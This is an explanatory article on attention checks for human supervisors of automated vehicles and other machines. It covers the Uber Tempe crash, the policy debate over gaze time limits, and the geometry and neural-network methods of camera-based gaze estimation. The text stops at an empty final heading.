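# Eye tracking and attention sensing as a check that a human supervisor is watching an automated system

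## Why a machine would check that its supervisor is watching

An attention check automatically tests whether the person supervising a machine is paying attention to it. The most common form is the driver monitoring system, which usually consists of an infrared camera facing the driver and software that estimates where the driver is looking and warns them when they look away from the road for too long. Carmakers fit these systems because a partly automated car can steer and hold its speed for long stretches and still miss something any driver would see, so someone has to be watching the road. The same need arises with pilots using autopilot, people who oversee vehicles remotely and people who review the output of AI systems. Most of the evidence on attention checks comes from cars.

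A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018, shows the problem in unusual detail. A test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The experimental driving system that Uber had added to the car, a Volvo XC90, was in control, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators examined the car's data and video from a camera pointed at the operator.

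The operator's phone, which she had put at the bottom of the center console before setting off, was streaming a television show. The car was moving for 31.5 of its almost 39 minutes on public roads, and she spent 34 percent of that moving time, nearly eleven minutes, looking down toward the console. Her longest unbroken look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap of the test route, along the same section of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. She last looked down six seconds before impact, looked up about five seconds later, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

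Uber relied on the operator to see an emergency like this one, but the car gave her almost no help. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk and classified the pedestrian variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not predict where she was going. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had programmed the software to wait one second before braking and not to alert the operator during that time. The first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the collision.

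Uber had a camera on the operator and a rule that made phone use punishable by dismissal, but nothing checked the footage for phone use while the car was moving. Managers reviewed recordings infrequently, usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule this way, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's footage. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance reward in the last quarter of 2017. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone.

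When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The chime would surely have sounded during the operator's 26.5-second look away. It might also have made her look up in time during the last one, which lasted only five seconds, depending on the exact threshold. Another safeguard was missing too, because Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-built emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

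### The supervisor's job

A person supervising an automated system has to watch it, notice when it is failing, and take over in time. For Uber's operator in Tempe, that meant keeping both hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, scanning the road, and intervening only if a collision was imminent. Uber also required the operator to log unusual events on a tablet, which meant sometimes looking away from the road.

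A failure can be hard to notice because a car that has failed to recognize a pedestrian can behave for several seconds just like one that has recognized her and is about to brake. Before the crash, the Uber car had begun to slow slightly for a right turn at the next intersection. An attentive operator could have mistaken this for a reaction to the woman in the road.

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from there a driver watching the road would normally have had the pedestrian in view. That driver would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds to stop before reaching her. Allowing for the chance of spotting her earlier, while still in the curve, the NTSB put the window for an attentive operator at two to four seconds and concluded that such an operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator's last glance at the console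 covered that entire window. Designers of attention checks therefore care about glances away of a few seconds, which most drivers would think harmless.

Telling people to pay attention is not enough. The operator had three weeks of training and had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. People tend to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch (the vigilance decrement), and they check a machine less once it has worked well for a while (automation complacency). The NTSB wrote of monitoring automation for failures that "humans are very poor at this task." The agency named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's weak oversight of its operators and its failure to adequately address complacency among the contributing factors.

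### Driving levels, and who has to notice the failure

How closely a supervisor must watch a machine depends on what it can do alone. For cars, the usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, or partial automation, it handles both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. From Level 3 upward, the system does all of the driving in the conditions it was built for. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over, while a Level 4 system does not need a person within those conditions. A Level 5 system is not limited to particular conditions.

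The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most here because it changes who is responsible for noticing that something is wrong. A Level 2 car may drive toward a hazard without detecting it, and so give no warning. The driver has to watch continuously to catch what the car misses, and can't do this reliably while looking away for five seconds out of every fifteen. A Level 3 car has to detect when it needs help and request it. Its driver can look at something else in the meantime but must stay in the seat, awake and able to respond. A Level 2 attention check therefore has to track where the driver is looking, whereas a Level 3 check can ignore gaze direction as long as the driver's eyes are open.

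The NTSB described Uber's car as Level 4 in intent, and the finished version would not have needed a driver. But the car was a prototype that everyone expected to make mistakes, so the woman in the driver's seat had the duties of a Level 2 driver.

### Present, awake, looking, understanding

"Paying attention" covers four increasingly demanding conditions: the supervisor is present in the seat or at the console, awake, looking at what needs watching, and understanding what they see. A check that establishes one condition may give no information about the next. A supervisor can be present and awake but looking elsewhere, or can look at the right thing without taking it in or realizing that it calls for action.

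The Tempe operator was present and awake. Marks on her seat belt showed that she was wearing it at the moment of impact, and investigators ruled out fatigue as a factor. A check for only presence and wakefulness would have passed her for the whole trip. Her failure was in where she looked, which a camera can measure. Her attention in the last second before impact is harder to judge. Her eyes were back on the road by then, so a gaze tracker would have scored her as attentive, but she still had to find the pedestrian, recognize the danger and turn the wheel. The video shows when she looked up, but it can't establish when she understood what she saw.

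A supervisor's understanding also changes more slowly than their gaze. A driver who checks a mirror for half a second still knows about the truck ahead, while one who has just looked up from a phone may need a moment to work out what is going on. Gaze can therefore underestimate or overestimate understanding, and much of the disagreement about attention checks is over how large these errors are.

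### Direct and indirect monitoring

Designers can monitor a supervisor's attention directly or indirectly. Direct monitoring senses the person, for example the eyes, eyelids and head. Indirect monitoring infers attention from what the person does to the controls. In cars, this has mostly meant measuring force on the steering wheel, because someone who keeps a hand on the wheel is probably still driving.

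That inference is weak. Force on the wheel is decent evidence that somebody is present and fair evidence that they are awake, but a driver can hold the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other. The method would also have been useless in Tempe, because Uber trained its operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel, and a sensor would have registered no force even from a perfectly attentive operator.

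Direct monitoring gets closer to measuring attention than indirect monitoring does, but it still doesn't measure attention itself. Head direction only roughly indicates where the eyes are pointed, since a driver can face forward while glancing down at their lap. Eye tracking solves that problem, but it can't show whether the driver understands what they are looking at. A camera also provides no check unless software or a person assesses the video during the drive. Uber's camera recorded its operator throughout the drive, but no software analyzed the video and nobody was watching it, so it was useful only to the investigators.

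### From the dead-man's pedal to the driver camera

Railways faced this problem long before cars did. A train driver must keep a dead-man's pedal or handle pressed, and letting go applies the brakes. This checks that the driver is present and, roughly, conscious, though a slumped body or a heavy bag can hold a pedal down. Engineers responded with the vigilance button, which the driver must press at intervals or in reply to a signal, but a practiced driver can do this with very little thought. Instruments that follow the eyes came from psychology. Around 1900 Edmund Huey studied reading with a lens that sat on the eye and moved a pointer, and later researchers avoided touching the eye by photographing light reflected from it. *The Oculometer* (Merchant, 1967) described a device that Honeywell had built for NASA to measure eye direction in real time, using the position of a reflection on the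 cornea relative to the pupil. It was mainly intended to let people, including astronauts, control machines by eye. Merchant also suggested using it as a "mental alertness monitor" and to check whether an analyst going through photographs had properly looked over the areas that automatic processing had flagged. The second use is an attention check on a person reviewing a machine's output. Merchant's subject had to look through an eyepiece, but the prototype in NASA's *Oculometer for Remote Tracking of Eye Movement* (1969) worked from about a meter away and also recorded blinks. Middleton, Hurt and colleagues (1977) used a remote oculometer to follow a pilot's gaze during test flights in a Twin Otter.

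Cars got their first driver camera in March 2006, on a Lexus sold in Japan. As Toyota (2005) had announced, a camera on the steering column detected which way the driver's face was turned, and if a collision looked likely while the driver was facing elsewhere, the warning came sooner. The camera changed only the timing of that warning and did not require the driver to watch the road otherwise. Two years later Toyota (2008) added a check on whether the driver's eyelids were properly open, to test for wakefulness. The larger change came in 2017, when General Motors (GM) introduced Super Cruise on the 2018 Cadillac CT6. Super Cruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on the highway, so it can't use a steering-force sensor to check their attention. According to Consumer Reports, an infrared camera watches the driver's eyes and head instead. The car prompts drivers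 who look away for too long, and IEEE Spectrum's *Cadillac Adds Level 2 Highway Autonomy With Super Cruise* explains that it keeps steering while the alerts escalate. Barry Walkup, the system's chief engineer, told Automotive Fleet that GM had added the attention function "to insist on driver supervision," and GM TechLink's *Common Questions on Super Cruise Operation* tells drivers they must "act as a supervisor for the system." GM (2026) reported that by late April 2026 customers had driven a billion miles hands-free in nearly 750,000 vehicles.

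## Four views of what an attention check can prove

GM put a camera in Super Cruise because its drivers take their hands off the wheel. Other carmakers required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and did without the camera. Safety agencies now want a camera and a limit on how long the driver can look away from the road. Some attention researchers want the camera but distrust the time limit. An older school of thought holds that people can't monitor a machine well, however closely someone checks on them. All sides agree that a Level 2 driver has to pay attention, and each accepts much of what the others say, but they disagree about what counts as evidence of attention.

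### Hands on the wheel

For several years, carmakers usually checked on drivers through the steering wheel. In 2017 the NTSB asked BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo, all of which relied on steering force alone, for better ways to sense a driver's engagement. Carrier Management (2017) described an Audi system, for speeds up to 40 mph, that required the driver to "check in" with the wheel every 15 seconds. It beeped if the driver didn't, and eventually stopped the car. United Nations rules for lane-keeping systems similarly required a first warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel.

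Tesla defended the method most openly. In 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had turned down eye tracking because of the cost, doubts that it would work, and concern that beeping from an oversensitive sensor would annoy drivers. A spokesperson replied, according to Electrek's *Tesla chose not to add eye-tracking to Autopilot because it's ineffective*, that Tesla had explored many technologies and settled on a sensor for hands on the wheel, combined with escalating visual and audio alerts. A driver who ignored repeated warnings could not switch Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, back on. Chief executive Elon Musk wrote on May 14, 2018, "Eyetracking rejected for being ineffective, not for cost," in a post that BGR's *Tesla's Autopilot Is Making Headlines Once Again For All The Wrong Reasons* reproduced. He didn't explain in the post why it was ineffective.

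Still, there is a reasonable case for sensing hands on the wheel. A driver who already has a hand there can correct the steering at once, without having to reach for the wheel first. The sensor also works in the dark and when the driver wears sunglasses, and it doesn't film the driver. If the driver's duty is to be ready to take over, keeping a hand on the wheel is at least part of that duty.

Tesla also considered drivers responsible for using Autopilot safely. When the NTSB pressed it to restrict Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for, Tesla answered that the driver decides where to use the system, and that it was safe on divided and undivided roads "as long as the driver remains attentive and ready ..." On that reading, the wheel sensor reminds drivers of a duty they have already accepted and doesn't have to prove that they are fulfilling it.

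The NTSB objected that this makes the whole system's safety depend on something the sensor can't establish, since a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. The agency was investigating the death of a Tesla driver in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Autopilot had steered his car out of its lane and into a damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph while he was, most likely, playing a game on his phone. The sensor registered force from his hands for 57 percent of the final minute. Autopilot gave no warning during the rest of that minute because, at the time, it allowed up to three minutes without hands in some highway conditions.

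The sensor detected no force when the car veered, so the crash is evidence against the generous limit on hands-off time at least as much as against the sensor. Tesla later shortened the limit, but this mainly makes drivers touch the wheel more often.

Carmakers conceded some of this. Tesla called driver engagement "extremely important," promised to keep evaluating other technologies, and had already built a driver-facing camera into the Model 3, though it was not yet active. Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW told the NTSB how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the agency found those replies acceptable, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB*. But NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes monitoring the driver's interaction with the wheel as the predominant but inadequate approach.

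### A limit in seconds

The NTSB prefers to measure gaze and hold it to strict limits. It argued in its Mountain View report that most crashes leave the driver less than three seconds to notice the danger and react, so a check that works on a scale of minutes is no use. A camera alone doesn't guarantee a better result. The agency's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers two 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system with a driver-facing camera. In both, the car hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

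In the first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's center screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second. After each glance, he looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds. The NTSB judged this too short for him to recognize a stopped car as a hazard, but each look at the road restarted the system's five-second countdown, so the software classified him as attentive. Ford had used a single-glance timer, which warns after one continuous look away of a set length. The NTSB concluded that a car also needs a cumulative rule, which adds up repeated short looks away. It wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to require such warnings in all new Level 2 cars.

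Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, already tests whether a car warns a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a stretch, or for a total of ten seconds within thirty. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so he would have exceeded the ten-second limit unless one of his looks at the road lasted two seconds.

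Euro NCAP (2025) also announced that from 2026 the highest ratings would require continuous eye and head tracking, and assistance systems that adjust their sensitivity to the driver's state. Toyota's 2006 camera was an early version of this idea. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, tests how accurately Level 2 cars track the driver's eyes and head and whether they detect a phone-sized object in the driver's hand. The EU has gone further than either body by making distraction warnings compulsory in new cars.

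According to a document on the European Commission's website, distraction draws attention away from activities critical for safe driving, so reducing it should reduce the risk of a collision. This supports warnings only if they reduce distraction. Fixed limits do have a practical advantage in a standard. A tester can look at a marked point in the cabin, start a clock, see whether the warning comes, and repeat the test in any make of car. A limit that varied with the traffic would be much harder to specify or test.

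These organizations don't treat a passing score as proof of attention. The NTSB wrote that the presence of a driver monitoring system "does not automatically eliminate driver disengagement." It found that Ford's camera couldn't distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held on top of the steering wheel, which is probably where the driver in the second crash, in Philadelphia, was holding hers. The IIHS still sees some value in checking for hands on the wheel, since it tests whether a driver can fool that check by attaching a weight. Euro NCAP acknowledges that drivers have complained of annoying warnings, one of the worries that reportedly discouraged Tesla from using eye tracking, and it now scores systems partly on whether people will accept them.

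In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her Level 2 Subaru but avoids its lane-centering. She conceded, "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted."

### Enough attention for the situation

A driver who stares straight ahead while crossing an intersection would satisfy any limit on looking away from the road, but might still drive into the path of a truck coming from the side. In *Minimum Required Attention*, Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute define a driver as attentive when the driver samples enough information to form and maintain a good-enough mental picture of the situation. By this definition, the driver at the intersection is inattentive because they sampled too little information. A driver can glance at a phone and still be attentive,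 as long as they sample enough.

The theory assumes that drivers satisfice, meaning they aim for a good enough result rather than the best possible one. It also assumes that they partly set their own pace, since they can slow down or wait for a quieter stretch of road to glance at the radio.

To apply the theory, an analyst must work out what the situation demands before looking at the gaze data. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, give the example of a driver who intends to go straight on at an intersection with a main road. Traffic could come from the right or the left, so the driver must check a target area on each side. Each target area has a zone on the driver's path where the check must happen. The zone starts where the driver can see along the main road and ends before the car enters the intersection. Traffic rules, sight lines and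 the driver's intended route determine its shape.

The driver in the example looks right, and their eyes happen to land on a cyclist leaving the intersection. Software that records only direction would log a glance to the right, away from the road ahead. An analyst coding the object would record "bicyclist." Under minimum required attention, the driver has made the required check for traffic from the right and must still check the left. The cyclist is irrelevant because the driver would have learned just as much from an empty road.

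Once a driver has looked enough at all the relevant areas, any remaining time is spare capacity, and the driver may look anywhere. In *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand*, Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström (2021) reviewed research that briefly blocks drivers' view to find out how much of the time they need to see the road. They argue that distraction warnings should allow for differences in spare capacity between situations and between drivers. If they are right, any single time limit on looking away will be too strict on an empty highway, too lenient at a busy junction, or both.

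Kircher and Ahlström also wanted a definition that didn't depend on hindsight. Suppose a driver turns across a cyclist's path and hits the cyclist. If the crash is the only evidence that the driver was inattentive, then inattention can't explain the crash. *Inattention and Uncertainty in the Predictive Brain* develops this objection. Minimum required attention specifies beforehand what the driver has to check, so an analyst can judge whether the driver was attentive regardless of whether there was a crash.

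Other researchers have tried to build some of this context into automatic measures. Ahlström and colleagues credit Trent Victor and his co-authors with "percent road center," the share of a driver's glances within a moving time window that fall on the road ahead. A driver above some minimum percentage counts as attentive. The measure's weakness is that the relevant information isn't always straight ahead. In 2011 Ahlström, Victor and two colleagues took the road's curvature into account, since a driver approaching a left-hand bend ought to look left. *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* (Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher, 2021) went further by adding elements of minimum required attention to an existing glance timer.

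Nobody has automated the full judgment, for reasons its supporters acknowledge. Ahlström and colleagues write that there is no straightforward way to tell when a driver has sampled enough. Drivers also pick up much of what they need through peripheral vision, which an eye tracker can't measure, and a human analyst who knows where the driver meant to go must still sort glances by purpose. Ahlström and colleagues concede to supporters of fixed limits that software can record gaze direction objectively and in real time. Kujala and colleagues add that spare capacity has no objective benchmark.

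The theory is also difficult to apply to Level 2 cars. Under it, drivers have spare time when they can predict what will happen, but someone supervising an automated car has to predict the car as well as the traffic. If the car might fail without warning anywhere along the road, it is hard to say how much of the supervisor's time is spare.

### Changing the job

*Ironies of Automation* (1983) questioned the supervisor's job itself, which the carmakers, agencies and researchers so far all take as given. Its author, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about people who oversee industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The remaining work is mostly watching for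 failures and taking over when one occurs, and automation makes people worse at both.

Bainbridge, relying on early research into the vigilance decrement, held that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and a complacent operator may not. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." The same problem affects any attention check that a person can satisfy by habit. A driver who glances up at the windshield to silence a chime may take in as little as the operator keeping the log.

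Taking over is harder still, because manual skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have only a beginner's skill when the process goes wrong and needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a current sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this sense, and someone responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that time. She also wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task," because if a company installs a computer that makes better decisions than a person could, the person has no good basis for rejecting one of them.

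She proposes changing the operator's job. A process that can stop cheaply and safely should shut itself down. If a failure could develop within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Automatic systems should fail obviously, without hiding a growing fault by compensating for it. Operators should control the process by hand for part of each shift or, if that is impractical, train on a simulator.

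Google chose to remove the supervisor. In the early 2010s it filmed employees trying out a highway driving system it was developing, also named AutoPilot but unrelated to Tesla's. Business Insider reports that some of them ignored their instructions and that Google ended the project after one fell asleep at about 55 mph. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* quotes John Krafcik, who later ran Google's self-driving spin-off Waymo, calling the findings "pretty scary." He said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness," and that the company had judged it unsafe to rely on an alert to bring them back. In a speech published by Waymo (2019), he added that people become more likely to trust such a system too much as it improves. The company had therefore committed to full autonomy, with "no driver monitoring,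 nor driver's license, required."

Krafcik has a stake in this argument, since Waymo's business depends on self-driving cars. Cameras are also good at detecting a sleeping driver, and loud alarms are good at waking one. His point about awareness is harder to answer, because a driver who looks up at an alarm still won't know what has been happening on the road.

Attention checks still have some value, and Bainbridge thought so too. She expected people to remain part of automated systems, because full automation may cost more than it is worth and the public may not accept dangerous systems with no human in them. She reviewed ideas for supporting these people, including the engineer William Rouse's suggestion that a computer could follow operators' eye movements and check that they were scanning their instruments properly. His suggestion is closer to minimum required attention than to a timer,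 since the computer would need information about which instruments the operator ought to be looking at.

### Where they disagree

Some of the disagreement is about whether a camera can track gaze well enough, in real cars with real drivers, to justify a warning. Musk's objection and every rule that uses gaze depend on the answer. Even if the tracking is good enough, someone still has to choose between a fixed time limit and a judgment about what the situation required. A fixed limit is easy to test, but it will sometimes warn a driver who has everything under control and fail to warn one who has missed the only thing that mattered.

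The case for gaze limits depends on people usually noticing what they look at. Ahlström and colleagues warn that people can look straight at an object and fail to process it, a failure psychologists call inattentional blindness. Alerts may make people more attentive over time, or people may only learn to satisfy the alerts, as Bainbridge's operators could fill in the log without paying attention.

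The NTSB and Bainbridge both consider people poor at monitoring reliable machines. The NTSB thinks better warnings and tighter limits can make up for enough of this weakness to be worth requiring, whereas Bainbridge thought the work itself had to change.

The remaining question is what anyone may demand of the people being watched. A camera pointed at a driver's face for a whole trip is more intrusive than a sensor in the steering wheel, and employers may be able to use the recordings to discipline workers. Stricter limits also produce more warnings, including some for people who were paying attention.

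## How a camera works out where a person is looking

Software estimates where a driver is looking from camera images of the driver's face. In each image, it finds the eyes, estimates the head's position and orientation, estimates which way the eyes are pointing, and traces that direction into the cabin to find what it meets. The two main methods for estimating eye direction are geometric and appearance-based. The geometric method measures a few points on the eye and uses the eye's anatomy to calculate the direction. The appearance-based method trains a neural network on pictures of people looking at known points, so that it learns to estimate the direction from a picture.

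### Face, eyelids and head

Driver cameras usually film in near-infrared light from their own lamps, so they can work at night without dazzling anyone. Infrared also makes the pupil easy to find, because the pupil reflects this light well, as *Model-Based 3D Gaze Estimation Using a TOF Camera* explains. A lamp right beside the lens makes the pupil look bright, the same effect that turns eyes red in flash photographs. If the lamp is further to one side, the pupil looks like a dark disc.

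*What Do You See in Vehicle?* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a 1280-by-800-pixel infrared camera behind the steering wheel, pointed at the driver's head. Software first finds the face in an image like this, then landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the eyelids and the nose. The gap between the eyelids shows whether the eye is open, which is most of the information needed to check whether a person is awake.

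The detectors that find a person's eyes in an image are neural networks. In *TransGaze-Object*, Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty (2026) trained one on 2,200 labeled images of 481 drivers to draw boxes around the face, eyes and irises. When the network finds only one iris, their software infers the position of the other, since the two eyes move together.

The software also uses the landmarks to work out the head pose, which is described by three numbers for the head's position and three for its rotation: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nodding) and roll (tilting toward a shoulder). It searches for the position and rotation at which the landmarks on a three-dimensional model of a face would line up with those in the image.

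Distance is the hardest of these to get from one camera, because a small face nearby looks much like a large face further away. Lindén, Sjöstrand and Proutiere (2018), in *Learning to Personalize in Appearance-Based Gaze Tracking*, began by assuming that everyone's eyes are 63 mm apart, roughly the human average, and calculated the distance to the face from how far apart the eyes appear in the image. This estimate is too large when the head is turned, because the eyes then appear closer together. A driver 65 cm from the camera who turns 30 degrees would seem to be about 75 cm away. Lindén and colleagues therefore trained their network to correct the estimate, using images of the face and both eyes.

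### The reflection on the cornea

The geometric method uses the glint, a small bright reflection of the lamp on the front of the eye. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Binocular Gaze Estimation with Single Camera and Single Light Source*, treat the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, as a spherical mirror with a radius of about 7.8 mm. The glint stays nearly still as the eye turns, like the highlight on a polished ball spinning in place. It moves a little because the eye doesn't turn exactly around the center of the cornea's curve, but the pupil moves much more. The offset between the glint and the center of the pupil therefore shows how far the eye has turned. A small sideways movement of the head hardly changes this offset because both points shift together.

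In the simplest arrangement, the lamp sits right beside the lens and the center of the cornea's curve lies directly behind the glint. Ignoring the way the cornea bends light, the angle θ between the camera and the direction of the eye is then given by:

sin θ = (e × D) / (f × K)

Here e is the offset in pixels between the glint and the pupil, D is the distance from the camera to the eye, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. K is the distance from the cornea's center of curvature to the center of the pupil, about 4 mm in a typical eye.

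The offsets between the pupil and the glint are tiny. Lindén and colleagues tested people sitting about 65 cm from a camera with a focal length of 3,679 pixels, so a millimeter at the eye covered between five and six pixels. At that scale, turning the eye 10 degrees moves the pupil about four pixels relative to the glint, and misplacing the pupil by one pixel changes the estimated gaze direction by about two and a half degrees. The geometric method therefore needs a sharp, close view of the eye. A driver camera has to cover every position the head might be in, so it usually captures the eyes with fewer pixels.

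The formula also needs the distance D, which a second lamp can supply because the two glints move closer together as the face moves away. The usual minimum for a tracker that lets people move their heads freely is therefore one camera and two lamps. Huang and colleagues tried to replace the second lamp by predicting where its glint would have been. In the image, the gap between two glints shrinks with the square of the distance, while the gap between the eyes shrinks in proportion to the distance. For any one person, the square of the gap between the eyes divided by the gap between the glints should therefore stay constant, and in tests on five people it nearly did. Adding the predicted glint gave better results than using a single glint, but worse than using two real ones. The method also assumes that the head is facing the camera, which is often untrue when a driver checks a mirror. Any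 tracker of this kind has trouble when the eye turns far to one side, because the glint may slide off the cornea.

### Why the tracker has to know the person

The glint and the pupil give the eye's optical axis, a line through the centers of the eyeball, cornea and pupil. People look along a different line, the visual axis, which runs through the cornea from the fovea, the small patch of the retina with the sharpest vision. The fovea sits slightly off the optical axis, so the two lines are about 5 degrees apart, a difference called the kappa angle. On a road 50 meters ahead, that is more than four meters, which is wider than a traffic lane.

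A camera can't measure the kappa angle directly because the fovea is hidden at the back of the eye. The angle also varies from person to person, so a fixed correction doesn't suit everyone, as *An Automatic Calibration Method for Kappa Angle* points out. The usual solution is calibration, in which the person looks at several points at known positions and the software adjusts its values for that person until the calculated lines of sight hit the points.

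Lindén and colleagues count three such values for each eye. Two describe where the fovea is, and getting them wrong shifts every estimate up, down or sideways. The third is K in the formula above, and getting it wrong makes every eye movement look too large or too small.

Some trackers fit a general formula that converts the offset between pupil and glint directly into a point on a screen, without modelling the eye's anatomy. Liu, Chi and Yang (2024), in *A review on personal calibration issues for video-oculographic-based gaze tracking*, report that the most common formula has 12 coefficients and that people calibrate it by looking at nine points. Each point gives two equations, one for horizontal position and one for vertical, so six points would be enough in theory, and the other three help to average out errors. These formulas lose accuracy when the head moves from its position during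 calibration.

### From a line to a part of the cabin

A direction alone doesn't show what someone is looking at, since two drivers of different heights can look in the same direction and see different things. The software also needs a starting point. Together, the two make a gaze ray:

g(t) = o + t × d

The origin o is a point at the eye or on the face, d is the direction, and t is the distance along the ray. If the software has a three-dimensional model of the cabin, it can calculate where the ray meets each surface. A flat surface consists of all the points p for which n · p = c, where n is the direction perpendicular to the surface and c is a constant that fixes its position. The ray reaches it at:

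t = (c − n · o) / (n · d)

The software then checks whether that point lies inside the outline of, for example, the center screen. If it does, and nothing else in the model blocks the line of sight, the software assigns the gaze to the "center screen" zone.

If the screen is 70 cm ahead of the driver's eyes, 40 cm to the right and 30 cm down, the driver's line of sight has to point about 30 degrees right and 20 degrees down to reach it. At that distance, an error of 5 degrees moves the estimated gaze point by seven or eight centimeters. This hardly matters when the driver is looking at the middle of a large screen, but it could be enough to confuse the screen's top edge with the bottom of the windshield.

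Researchers often don't have a model of the cabin's shape, as a carmaker would. Cheng and colleagues instead calculated where the gaze ray met three imaginary planes at right angles to each other. They trained a neural network to use those three points and features from the face image to choose among nine zones, including the mirrors, the steering wheel, the center screen and two parts of the windshield. The network was right 82 percent of the time with both inputs, 79 percent with the image features alone and 75 percent with the points alone.

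A model of the cabin contains only the objects its designers put there. A ray toward a phone on top of the steering wheel, where the Philadelphia driver probably held hers, continues through the windshield. If the model doesn't include the phone, the software will assign the gaze to the road, however accurately it tracks the eyes.

### Learning the direction from pictures

An appearance-based tracker feeds an image of the face, the eyes or both into a neural network, which outputs a gaze direction without having to locate the glint or the edge of the pupil. An ordinary color camera can be enough, according to *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026), whereas the geometric method needs special hardware such as infrared lamps.

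Researchers need many images labeled with the true direction of gaze to train the network. Cheng and colleagues stuck numbered red dots around the inside of a car and asked 125 people to look at them in a set order. Each person said the dot's number aloud, to confirm they were looking at the right one, and kept looking at it for three seconds. They did the sequence three times: once moving only their eyes as far as they could, once also turning their heads, and once moving freely. Some repeated it with glasses, masks or sunglasses. This produced 44,705 images.

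The label for each image is the direction from the face to the dot, calculated as (t − o) divided by its length, where o is the position of the face and t is the position of the dot. Measuring t was difficult because the dots were behind or beside the driver camera and never appeared in its images. The researchers temporarily installed a depth camera facing the dots and put a transparent chessboard between the two cameras. Each camera recorded one side of the board, which let the researchers calculate how the cameras were positioned relative to each other and convert the dots' positions from the depth camera's coordinates to the driver camera's.

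During training, the software calculates a loss, a number that grows with the difference between the network's output and the label. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of images. Cheng and colleagues used the absolute difference between the predicted and true directions as the loss. *SGAP-Gaze* (Sharma and Chakraborty, 2026) combined a term that depends on the angle between the two directions with one that depends on the distance between the tips of the arrows representing them. Lindén and colleagues used the distance by which the gaze ray missed its target.

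The choice of targets matters as much as the loss. Lindén and colleagues found that their network's rays passed close to the targets but started in badly wrong places. All the targets lay in roughly one plane, so the network could make up for a wrong starting point with a wrong direction and still hit the target. Such a ray is correct only at the depth of that plane. This may not matter for someone using a laptop, but it matters for a driver, who looks at a speedometer less than a meter away and then at a truck 80 meters ahead. In a test with artificial eye images, spreading the targets over three depths greatly reduced the error.

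*Calibration-Free Mobile Eye-Tracking Using Corneal Imaging* explains that appearance-based trackers may work at low resolution because they use the entire eye image. The pattern of light and dark in a blurred eye can still change when the eye turns left, even if the pupil has no measurable edge. In a small image of a face, however, the eyes take up few pixels, and a network can learn to rely on the head and neglect them. Cheng and colleagues countered this by making their network estimate the direction separately from fine detail and from coarse features, with a loss for each, before combining them.

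### New cameras and new faces

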